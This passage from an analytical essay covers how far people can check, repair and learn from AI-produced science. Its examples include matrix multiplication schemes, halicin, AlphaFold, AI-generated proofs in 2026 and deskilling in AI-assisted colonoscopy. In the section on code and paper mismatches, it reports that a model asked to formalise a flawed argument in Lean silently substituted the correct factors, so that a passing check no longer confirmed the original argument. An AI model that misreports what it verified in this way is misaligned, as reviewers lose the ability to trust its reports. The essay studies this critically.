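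The method starts from any correct scheme and makes small changes that keep it correct. Suppose a scheme uses the products ab and ac. It could compute a(b + c) and ac instead, and recover ab by subtraction. This change, which Kauers and Moosbauer call a flip, doesn't reduce the number of multiplications by itself, but it changes which products the scheme uses. After many flips, a scheme may contain ab, ac and a(b + c). The third is the sum of the other two, so one multiplication is unnecessary. Their program makes flips at random, up to 100 million within minutes, and removes a multiplication whenever it can.

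When they started from the standard method for five-by-five matrices, which uses 125 multiplications, their program got no lower than 97. When they started from AlphaTensor's scheme with 96, it reached 95 "within seconds". To reach 95, they needed AlphaTensor's result, but not its method or any explanation of why 96 multiplications were enough. To multiply four-by-four matrices by four-by-five matrices, they did not need AlphaTensor's result either. AlphaTensor had found a scheme with 63 multiplications, and their program reached 60 from the standard method, again modulo 2.

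Kauers and Moosbauer also tried to make the schemes work for ordinary numbers. The procedure extends a solution from arithmetic modulo 2 to modulo 4, then modulo 8, and so on. Each stage requires solving linear equations, and if these have no solution, the procedure cannot extend that scheme. By then they had more than 100,000 schemes with 47 multiplications and more than 30,000 with 95. Every one failed at the first stage. A five-by-five scheme with 97 multiplications succeeded and beat the record of 98 for ordinary numbers.

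AlphaEvolve's later scheme with 48 multiplications had a similar defect, because it used complex numbers. In June 2025 Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic transformed it into a version that needs only fractions.

Flip searches have continued to break records. In *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes*, Moosbauer and Poole (2025) considered only schemes with certain symmetries, which left far fewer to search. They reached 93 multiplications for five-by-five matrices and 153 for six-by-six, where the record had been 160. In *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication*, Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026) ran the search at over a billion steps per second and found a seven-by-seven scheme modulo 2 with 245 multiplications, three fewer than the previous record. They also found a gap in an earlier proof about which schemes a search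 can reach, and proved a simpler version for arithmetic modulo 2.

AlphaTensor was difficult to copy. Sun and Li (2024) rebuilt it in *OpenTensor* and complained of its "massive tricks" and missing source code. The missing code hardly mattered to researchers working on the records, because they had their own method, which anyone can follow. They do not depend on DeepMind to find the next scheme, although they still need a computer to run their method and nobody can explain why 93 multiplications are enough.

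### Halicin

People can check a prediction about a drug only by experiment, and experiments never cover every case. In *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on 2,335 molecules, each labelled by whether it stopped the gut bacterium *E. coli* from growing. They had the network rank several thousand existing drugs and drug candidates, and tested 99 of the highest-ranked in the laboratory. Only 51 worked, so a high ranking was right only about half the time. The ranking was still useful, because very few molecules chosen at random would have worked.

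One of the 51 was a compound that chemists had made to block a human enzyme. The researchers renamed it halicin. Its structure is unlike that of ordinary antibiotics, and it cured mice infected with a strain of *Acinetobacter baumannii* that resists every standard drug. Tests also revealed weaknesses. Its results against drug-resistant *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, another common cause of hospital infections, were "far from ideal", according to *In Vivo Effect of Halicin on Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus-Infected Caenorhabditis elegans*.

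The network's ranking came without an explanation, and its training data did not include how any of the drugs worked. The researchers found out how halicin works by studying bacteria. Bacteria maintain a difference in acidity across their membranes and use it as a source of energy, and halicin destroys that difference. This may have nothing to do with why the network ranked halicin highly.

An antibiotic usually has to be modified when bacteria become resistant to it, and two studies of halicin had different results on how soon that might happen. *Safety and efficacy evaluation of halicin as an effective drug* reports growing *Staphylococcus aureus* for 90 days in half the dose that would stop it. By the end, it took eight times as much halicin to stop the bacteria. In *Halicin*, a study of bacteria that infect animals, the dose needed for the same strain had not changed after 40 rounds of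 growth, while the dose of ciprofloxacin, a standard antibiotic, had risen 32-fold. The longer exposure in the first study may explain the difference.

The researchers who did see resistance sequenced the bacteria and found 18 small mutations in their genes, including one in a gene already linked to resistance to another drug. These mutations, and what is known about how halicin works, give chemists a starting point if they want to modify the drug. They could work as they do with antibiotics from moulds and soil bacteria, without using the network.

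Finding more antibiotics like halicin is harder without a model. Stokes and colleagues used theirs to screen more than 107 million further molecules, too many to go through by hand, then tested 23 and found eight that worked. But in 2023 members of the same group published a search with models that also identified which part of a molecule was responsible for its predicted effect. This led them to a new structural class of compounds active against drug-resistant staphylococci. Once chemists know the class, they can make and test variants of it themselves.

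### A circuit that worked on one chip

People who know the method that produced a result may still be unable to repair the result by thinking about it. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex wanted a circuit that could distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. He used a chip on which a string of bits sets how the components are connected. Starting with 50 random strings, he tested each on the real chip, kept the better ones, combined and mutated them, and repeated this for several thousand generations. The final circuit distinguished the tones almost perfectly.

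Thompson had allowed the circuit only 100 of the chip's cells and no clock, which designers normally use to measure time. A signal crosses a cell in a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts a thousandth of a second. He disabled cells one at a time and found that most did nothing, but a few mattered even though no wire connected them to the output. They presumably influenced the others through electrical side effects that designers of digital circuits try to eliminate.

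Anyone could check the circuit by playing the two tones and reading the output. Unlike a check against the Brent equations, this test covered only that part of that chip, at about that temperature. The same string of bits worked less well in another corner of the chip, and the design did not transfer reliably to other chips of the same type.

Thompson restored the circuit in its new position by running the evolutionary search for about another hundred generations. A conventional engineer would have found the part of the design that relied on an accident of the hardware and replaced it, but Thompson could not easily do this because such accidents were part of how the circuit worked. He later evolved sturdier circuits by testing each candidate on several chips at different temperatures. After long and careful measurement, he and Paul Layzell explained much of how the original circuit worked.

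Premise 3 holds for this repair, since Thompson had to go back to the machine. But he did not depend on an owner, because the search is simple enough for a student to program. Engineers could also avoid the problem by rejecting any component that they can test only on the chip where it was made.

### AlphaFold's predictions and the theory of folding

Biologists can check AlphaFold's predictions by experiment, but they will check only a small fraction. By 2024 it had predicted the structures of over 200 million proteins. The Protein Data Bank, the main archive of experimentally determined structures, held about 170,000 in 2020. Determining a structure by experiment can take months, and for some proteins nobody has managed it.

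There is good evidence of AlphaFold's average accuracy, because the organisers of a regular competition have tested it on structures that experimenters had solved but not yet published. The average does not identify which predictions are wrong. AlphaFold's confidence scores for each part of a structure help, but in 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with experimental data and found that, although many fitted closely, some with the highest confidence were wrong in places. They recommended treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses, which Duede's argument also supports.

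Most scientists who use AlphaFold's predictions do not test them, according to the paper *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*. In drug research, for instance, they may take a predicted protein shape, use other software to design molecules that fit it, and test the molecules. If one of them binds to the protein, that is indirect evidence that the predicted shape was right. If none does, the shape, the molecules or both may be at fault.

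The paper sets out three claims that cannot all be true: (1) AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge; (2) an untested prediction is not scientific knowledge unless it follows from a theory, law or mechanism already known to science; and (3) scientific knowledge cannot rest on principles that no human can access. The paper accepts the first two and rejects the third, so it must accept that a principle of protein folding could be known to science even though no scientist knows it.

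Giving up the second claim would be less drastic. The paper defends it by comparing AlphaFold with a lottery. Someone holding one ticket in a million will almost certainly lose, but does not know that the ticket will lose. The comparison is fair as a point about what counts as knowledge. But a biologist deciding whether to rely on a structure needs to know how often such predictions fail and what the consequences of a failure would be, and neither depends on whether the prediction counts as knowledge.

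It is also doubtful that AlphaFold contains such a principle, since it learned from the outcomes of folding. Mizrahi quotes the biophysicist Shi-Jie Chen and colleagues, who compare this to skipping to the last scene of a film: "we know how it ends, but we don't know why". The committee that awarded the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry said that AlphaFold's creators had solved a 50-year-old problem, by which it meant predicting protein structures. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since the committee was concerned with which shape a protein takes and Chen and colleagues with how it gets there.

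The difference affects what people can do with the predictions. Experimenters can correct a slightly wrong prediction against their own measurements, and they often use predictions as a first draft in this way. For a new protein, they still need either AlphaFold or an experiment. DeepMind made the code of AlphaFold 2 public, but some of its successors are closed. Someone who wants to know why a protein sometimes folds wrongly needs a theory of the process as well.

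### Building on results that nobody has checked

A single wrong structure may cost a laboratory a few months. The risk is greater when scientists use one unchecked result to produce the next, which is how Zittrain expects intellectual debt to build up. Suppose a project rests on fifty results from a machine, all of them necessary, and each is 99 per cent reliable. The chance that they all hold is

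0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

Now suppose that people check every result, that the checks catch nine errors in ten, and that someone corrects the errors they catch. The chance that a step is wrong falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the chance that all fifty hold rises to

0.999^50 ≈ 0.95

The chance that everything holds falls below one half after 69 steps without checks, and after 693 with them. This calculation depends on whether somebody tests the results, not on whether anybody understands them. Checking matters even more when the source is less reliable. About half of the top-ranked molecules that Stokes and colleagues tested worked, so a plan that relied on two such predictions without testing them would succeed only about a quarter of the time.

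Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. Errors from a single model are probably not independent. If the model is weak on one type of protein, it may get twenty of them wrong together. In the extreme case, where the fifty results are either all right or all wrong, the chance that they all hold is 0.99 rather than 0.61, but any failure means that all fifty are wrong. In the opposite extreme, where no two errors ever occur together, the chance is 0.50.

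If the checks catch nine errors in ten, the chance that all fifty hold is at least 0.95, however the errors are related. But a second model trained on the same data may have the same weakness as the first and miss the errors it should catch, and then the chance falls back towards what it was without checks. A laboratory test or the Brent equations do not share the model's weaknesses, so they are usually a better check than another model.

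Premise 3 is therefore mostly wrong about checking. People checked AlphaTensor's schemes, halicin and Thompson's circuit without knowing how the machine had arrived at them, and they can check any AlphaFold structure if they are willing to spend months on it. The premise is closer to the truth about repair and extension. People could repair or extend these results without the machine only if they had other knowledge to work from, such as the algebra behind flips or the biology of bacterial membranes. Without such knowledge, as with Thompson's circuit, they had to run the search again.

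People can test a result without knowing how a machine found it, but machines may produce results faster than people can test them. AlphaFold has predicted more than a thousand structures for every one that the Protein Data Bank held in 2020. Biologists will have to choose which to test, and either rely on the program's record for the rest or leave them unused.

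## Mathematical proofs that are verified but not yet understood

Since 1976 mathematicians have had some proofs that they can check but learn little from, and in 2026 AI systems may have added hundreds more. A proof should be more instructive than a test of one of AlphaFold's structures, because the proof contains every step from the assumptions to the conclusion, while the test establishes little beyond whether the structure is right. Mathematics is therefore where premise 3 should be most likely to fail.

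### The argument over the four-colour theorem

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician had read Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem from beginning to end and seen that it worked. He imagined a community of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius named Simon. Simon proves many theorems in the ordinary way, then starts to justify difficult steps by reporting that he has checked them. He is so reliable that the Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought human mathematicians were now treating a computer as the Martians treated Simon. They had good reasons to trust it, but only the kind an experimenter has for trusting an instrument.

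According to Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, confidence in the four colour theorem grew slowly and became almost universal once mathematicians had a simpler proof, which still needed a computer. By 2005 there was also a formal proof. But nobody has found a short argument that shows why four colours are enough.

The American mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the controversy had less to do with reliability than with people's wish to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He had seen results come faster than understanding in his own career. In the 1970s he quickly proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and wrote them up in a dense, conventional style. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field and warning students to avoid it because they thought he was about to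 finish it, although many good questions remained open. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his ideas, and that field grew.

Thurston kept nothing secret, and anyone could ask him questions. So people may not learn from a proof even when it is published in full and its discoverer is available to explain it.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, is less troubled by proofs that nobody understands as a whole. He told Live Science that some papers have twenty authors, each of whom understands only their own part, and "that's fine". In his example, though, at least one author understands each part and can probably fix any gap a reader finds in it. A machine's proof may have parts that no person has understood.

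### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. The problem is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can do that, so if such a flow existed, the equations would stop describing fluids at some point.

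OpenAI's proof constructs a flow that breaks down in this way. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth force sets it moving, and a vortex spirals inward, growing longer and thinner as it speeds up. The fluid's energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks. The hard part is making the very large terms in the equations cancel precisely enough that the force stays smooth while the speed grows without limit.

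OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the system found the proof. The company ran groups of agents, which were copies of an unreleased model that worked on their own and sent each other messages. Nearly 100 of them first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and passed useful ideas between groups. The successful group of about 10,000 agents finished about 88 hours after the first ones started. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to write a version of the proof in Lean.

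Like DeepMind's account of AlphaGo, this is a method that only people with the machine can use, and it does not explain how anyone might have thought of that vortex. The agents' 2.7 million messages about the problem may contain some of that reasoning, but reading one every ten seconds for eight hours a day would take about two and a half years.

The written proof is 166 pages long. Two weeks after its release, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof but had learned little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thought the proof could advance the field after serious rewriting, but said that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". He complained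 that it does not distinguish the important parts from the routine ones or show how one idea leads to another.

But two weeks is a short time. The only other Millennium problem solved by then was the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in papers posted in 2002 and 2003. The papers were so terse that several teams needed about three years to write out the details. According to Hindustan Times, mathematicians were still trying to follow the Navier–Stokes proof at the end of October, but Perelman's readers had got no further after seven weeks.

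Mathematicians can also find some of the ideas in work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in his spare time, who had been using AI tools on closely related problems. They published drafts of three papers, about 245 pages in all, the night before OpenAI's announcement. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that OpenAI's approach was broadly the same as theirs. Buckmaster told NPR that his drafts were rushed too, but that the introduction "has all the key ideas". He believes OpenAI knew more about their work than it has admitted. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs, though it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to train its models.

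Nobody has won the prize either. The institute's rules require publication and at least two years of scrutiny, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, and OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, adds that the proof seems to qualify only through a disputed loophole in the official wording.

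### What a Lean check guarantees

A formal proof in Lean consists of definitions, a statement of the theorem and a proof written as code. A small program at the core of Lean, the kernel, checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier steps. The keyword "sorry" lets an author skip a step, so people must also check that the code contains no "sorry" and no extra axioms. If the code passes these checks, the formal statement follows from the axioms. Readers need to study only that statement and the definitions it uses, even if the proof runs to a million lines.

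Formal verification removes most of the risk that a long proof contains a hidden mistake. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, told The Indian Express that a bug in the proof checker's kernel could let invalid reasoning through. That is unlikely, since the kernel is small and many people have examined it.

A more common danger is that the formal statement doesn't mean what people think it means. In Lean's standard library, for example, any number divided by zero equals zero, a convention that keeps the code simple. A formal statement that contains a division may therefore be true where the ordinary version makes no sense, so somebody who knows the subject has to compare the two.

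The dispute over OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof is mostly about what it proves. The five physicists who assessed it checked that the Lean code addressed the right problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied that it proves the theory exists. Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes "weak existence". A proof of weak existence shows that a series of approximations has some limit, but leaves the properties of the limit largely unknown. Arthur Jaffe, one of the two people who wrote the official description, was also on the committee that approved the proof, so this is a disagreement between specialists. Lean cannot settle it, because Lean can certify the code but not whether the theorem is the one physicists wanted.

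### When the code and the paper differ

OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof both as a paper for people to read and as Lean code for a computer to check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the code does not verify the paper.

The first example is the easy claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. This is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). GPT-6 Astra was given a proof that used the wrong factors, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and was asked to write that argument in Lean. At x = 0, the wrong factors give −1, but the correct value is 1. Astra's Lean code passed the check because Astra had used the correct factors without saying so, so the result did not confirm the original argument.

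OpenAI's paper and code differ in a similar way. At one point the proof needs to solve an equation for an unknown function, given another function F, and to show that the solution N⁻¹F is not too large. The two versions are:

Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖F‖ₘ measures the largest values of F and its derivatives up to order m, while Cₘ and Kₘ are constants. The paper controls the solution with four more derivatives of F, but the code needs five, so it proves a weaker estimate than the paper claims. The difference comes from breaking F down into waves of different frequencies k. Each extra derivative reduces the contribution of the high frequencies by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and solving the equation loses one such factor. Four derivatives therefore leave (1 + |k|)⁻³, and five leave (1 + |k|)⁻⁴. Both have a finite sum over k in two dimensions, so either argument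 can work.

The second mismatch is more substantial. For an estimate involving the fluid's pressure, the code proves a different bound by a different argument, with an extra quantity that is not in the paper's version. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. The code still proves the theorem, and the paper may also be right, but the paper's argument needs the same scrutiny as any other.

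Bastounis and colleagues attribute the mismatches to how AI systems write formal proofs. The system drafts code, checks whether Lean accepts it, and revises until it does. Nothing in this process rewards staying close to the paper, and if the paper contains a mistake, the system can succeed only by departing from it. They also argue that no program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, a task they show to be harder than the halting problem, which no computer can solve in general. That result covers all possible texts, but specialists can still compare one paper with its code. The team did this with the help of Astra, which took a little over three minutes to set out each discrepancy, but checking by hand was slow.

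OpenAI replied that its models might have produced two distinct proofs. This may well be true, and it is reassuring about the theorem, but not for anyone trying to learn from it. The paper is hard to read, and no one has fully verified its argument. The verified argument is in code that is even harder to read. A mathematician who gets stuck on a step in the paper may not find that step in the code.

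People used to learn by checking proofs. In 2020 the German mathematician Peter Scholze, unsure of one of his own theorems, asked for help verifying it in Lean. Johan Commelin and a group of volunteers confirmed the critical part in about six months. In the process, Commelin found a replacement for one of the heavier tools in the proof, and Scholze wrote that he now better understood what made the proof work. The work was instructive because people had to decide how to express each step.

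AI systems can now formalise proofs far more quickly than people can. Thomas Hales proved a 400-year-old conjecture about packing spheres, and the formal version took about 20 years of human labour and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines. People can be much surer of such results than before, but a mathematician who receives 13 million finished lines does not learn what Commelin learned by writing his own.

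### A counterexample that people could use

In May 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated result that mathematicians took up much faster. In 1946 Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square, for example, make four such pairs, since the diagonals are too long. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows more slowly than n^(1+δ), however small the fixed positive number δ is. OpenAI's model found arrangements that exceed this limit. According to TensorFeed, the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Will Sawin verified the proof, and Sawin improved the result to δ = 0.014.

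Mathematicians then rewrote the argument for human readers. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that within a week of OpenAI's announcement, researchers had adapted the argument's main technique to disprove another major conjecture. OpenAI also says the result has inspired further work. If these accounts are right, people extended a machine's discovery without having the model that made it, contrary to premise 3. They may have used other AI tools, but they did not have to wait for OpenAI to produce the next result.

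This proof was much more useful than the Navier–Stokes one, probably because specialists worked on it and made it readable to others. The kind of result can't explain the difference, since both are counterexamples from unreleased OpenAI models. With Navier–Stokes, the people best placed to do that work were in a public dispute with the company. Maynard called it a "scrappy, messy battle" that could have been a demonstration of people and AI working together.

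The readers' own experience probably helped too. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the mathematicians who praised the result, had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Someone who has been stuck on a problem can recognize which step is new. But Navier–Stokes had many such readers as well, so experience can't fully explain the difference. The unit distance argument may also be easier, and two cases are too few to separate these explanations. If someone rewrites the Navier–Stokes proof well and its ideas still don't spread, that would be evidence that the mathematics is the obstacle, not the writing.

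Good references make a proof easier to learn from because they lead readers to existing explanations of its ideas. When OpenAI published its ten results in August, specialists found that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, Scientific American reports. OpenAI had also released a document in which the model reconstructed how each proof came together, according to Willison (2026). Such a reconstruction may be a good guide to the proof even if it does not accurately record the model's method, but less so if it leaves out borrowed ideas.

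### The manuscripts of October

On 6 October OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important assumption in computer science, and a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, according to International Business Times. The hypothesis predicts that all the interesting points where the zeta function equals zero have a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians knew that none had a real part of 1 or more, but nobody had been able to lower that limit. The new result, if correct, lowers it to 7/8. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who did this would win an "instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics, Hindustan Times reports.

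OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers. Most came from one fixed procedure that used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. However, people edited the text of the zeta result to make it more readable, according to Free Press Journal.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them, which invalidated a construction that the other two depended on. This is a small example of how one error can undermine several results, and it would have been worse if people had already built on them. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) attributes the discovery to outside experts.

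The changes to the fourteen revised manuscripts included repaired proofs, clearer assumptions and an updated citation. Together the withdrawals and revisions affected 17 of 722 manuscripts, a little over 2 per cent, but that is a minimum because few people had read the manuscripts. Of the 719 remaining main results, 300 had Lean proofs in October and 419 did not. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most to be correct or fixable, but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

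The readers who tried had mixed experiences. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University thought some of the texts were so poor that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, in Chile, found that the ones he read cited other mathematicians better than before. Melissa Lee of Monash University described a colleague who could not understand the manuscript about one of his own favourite problems. This last case is the most worrying for learning, because the colleague was the kind of reader who should have been able to use the manuscript.

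Andrew Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. A list of failures would help people choose what to work on and show them the limits of the model's abilities. Several mathematicians suspect that the model itself proposed some of the problems it solved, because those problems are so specific. OpenAI did not respond to questions about this.

Later in October OpenAI tried other ways of publishing. It released a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve a standard kind of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hundreds of papers assume the hypothesis is true, so if the disproof is correct, somebody will have to work out which of their results still hold. That would be a large job even if the proof itself needs no corrections. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in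 mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the company asked outside experts, including the scientists who proposed the hypothesis, to explain the result in their own words. They will get the credit for what they write.

### Whether the companies should release results early

On 11 September, some 25 Fields Medal winners published an open letter, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", warning that AI companies' rush to solve famous problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics. Another statement, with more than 8,000 signatures, accused OpenAI of leaving no time to write the Navier–Stokes proof properly or to cite earlier work. The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which has more than 3,000 signatories and the support of the International Mathematical Union, is broader and milder. It calls on researchers to disclose their use of AI,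 protect authors' rights and keep people responsible for mathematical results.

In support of publishing, OpenAI argues that people should know how quickly AI is advancing, and that tests on hard problems help it build better tools for scientists. It could also cite the unit distance result, which benefited other people within days. Withholding that proof until the company's own staff had written a good explanation would have delayed those benefits.

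The critics also object to secrecy. In September, when OpenAI announced that it had solved more than 100 problems but did not say which ones, mathematicians complained that they could not check the claim. The company then helped set up an independent panel of mathematicians, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence. The panel urged AI companies to publish results promptly, with details of the model, prompts and computing used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

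The Yang–Mills proof showed how waiting for formal verification can go wrong. *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, by Woit, reports that OpenAI's models had written a first proof by 9 September, but the company held it back until the Lean version was finished on 16 October. After the announcement, while only the committee could read the proof, the advisory group called for its immediate release. As a compromise, Alex Townsend of Cornell University suggested that the October manuscripts with Lean proofs be published first. That would have reduced the number of errors but not made the manuscripts easier to understand.

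Critics and companies disagree more deeply about whether AI systems should be solving these problems at all. The advisory group asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on their private models, and OpenAI refused. In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, the Fields medallist Terence Tao argued that further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" is now harming mathematics. He compares famous open problems to lighthouses, which guide people but are not their destination. The failed attempts and partial results along the way can be worth more than the solution. In *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems* (Metz, 2026), he says that handing such problems to AI is like having machines lift the weights at the gym.

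The companies can repair the harm by publishing better papers if it comes from bad writing and missing references, but this will help less if Tao is right that people lose something once they know a machine has solved the problem. His argument seems weaker for Navier–Stokes, where people already had about 90 years of attempts to learn from, than for newer and smaller problems that nobody had spent long on. Students can still attempt solved problems, as they do with textbook exercises, but few researchers will spend years looking for another way to prove a known result. Thurston's colleagues stopped working on foliations when they merely expected him to finish the subject.

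Gowers, who broadly supports the Leiden Declaration but has not signed it, fears the "possible destruction of mathematical culture". He imagines a literature that grows enormously within a decade or two while no community of people truly understands it.

### How long it would take to read everything

Tao has also warned that mathematics could go from a shortage of proofs to an overload, in which results arrive faster than people can process them. Some rough numbers show how soon this could happen. Suppose that a team of specialists needs three weeks to understand one of OpenAI's 372 families of results and write a readable account of it, and that twenty teams do nothing else. Then

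time = (families × weeks per family) / teams = (372 × 3) / 20 = 55.8

so the teams would need about 56 weeks to get through what OpenAI published in one evening.

The estimate of three weeks per family is only a guess. If each family took seven weeks, about as long as mathematicians had spent on the Navier–Stokes proof by the end of October, twenty teams would need 130 weeks, or two and a half years. But people do not have to read everything. Buzzard thought 7 of his 30 manuscripts were relevant. If the same share held for all 372 families, about 87 would be worth the effort, and the teams could finish them in 13 weeks at three weeks each. Somebody would still have to read enough of the rest to reject them. Even the summaries filled about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found them overwhelming.

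In the long run, the rate at which new results arrive matters more than the size of the first batch. OpenAI said in September that its model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month. If results kept arriving at that rate and each took a team three weeks to explain, twenty teams could explain about 29 a month, and the backlog would grow by at least 70 a month. Keeping up would take about 69 teams. Teams also could not simply move to the field with the longest backlog, because a number theorist cannot take over a manuscript on operator algebras.

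AI systems could help each team work faster. Outsiders have already used them to write explanations of the Yang–Mills code, though a person still has to read the explanation and decide whether it is right. More teams could also take part if there were money to pay them. OpenAI plans to pay for workshops, which partly answers Sundararajan's complaint that the company was asking researchers to do the checking unpaid. But most of the people who can explain these proofs are research mathematicians, who will have weeks less for their own research if they do this work.

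## What reliance does to human skill and to access

Mathematicians who spend weeks explaining a machine's proof still practise mathematics, but people who hand a task over to a machine may get no practice. Premise 4 implies that their ability will decline while they continue to rely on the machine and its owner.

This prediction could refer to three losses. A skill that someone already has may fade, as when a doctor who works with AI gets worse at working without it. A beginner may never acquire a skill because the machine does the exercises. And people may never acquire a skill that only the machine has, such as finding a vortex like the one in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Most studies of AI and skill concern the first two losses, while the dependence argument is mainly about the third. The studies are still relevant to it because people need ordinary skills to check a machine's results,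 repair them or look for their own.

### Endoscopists who worked with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can help by drawing a box around suspicious spots on the screen.

Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021, after which the date of an examination determined whether doctors used it. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell by 6 points, from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, with a margin of error for the fall from 1.6 to 10.5 points, according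 to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

All the doctors got the system at about the same time, so anything else that changed that winter could also have affected the rate. Zhou notes that it is unclear whether all the later patients were in that group by random assignment, and that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their searching. The result is more convincing, though, because the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and this should have raised the rate slightly. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, which suggests that any decline was in spotting less dangerous growths.

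A later trial in Norway found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often each doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
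|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the loss may be a habit that wears off. An earlier eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when AI is on, and a doctor who alternates between working with and without AI might keep that habit when it is off.

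But the Norwegian trial does not rule out a decline nearly as large as the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.12. Their detection rate before was 28.3 per cent, which gives odds of 0.283/0.717, or about 0.395. Multiplying by 0.76, the low end of the range, gives odds of 0.300 and a detection rate of 0.300/1.300, or 23.1 per cent, a fall of about five points.

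The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their examinations in the last phase came an average of 17 months after those in the first. Improvement over that time could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven performed 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem about a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI also did not decline.

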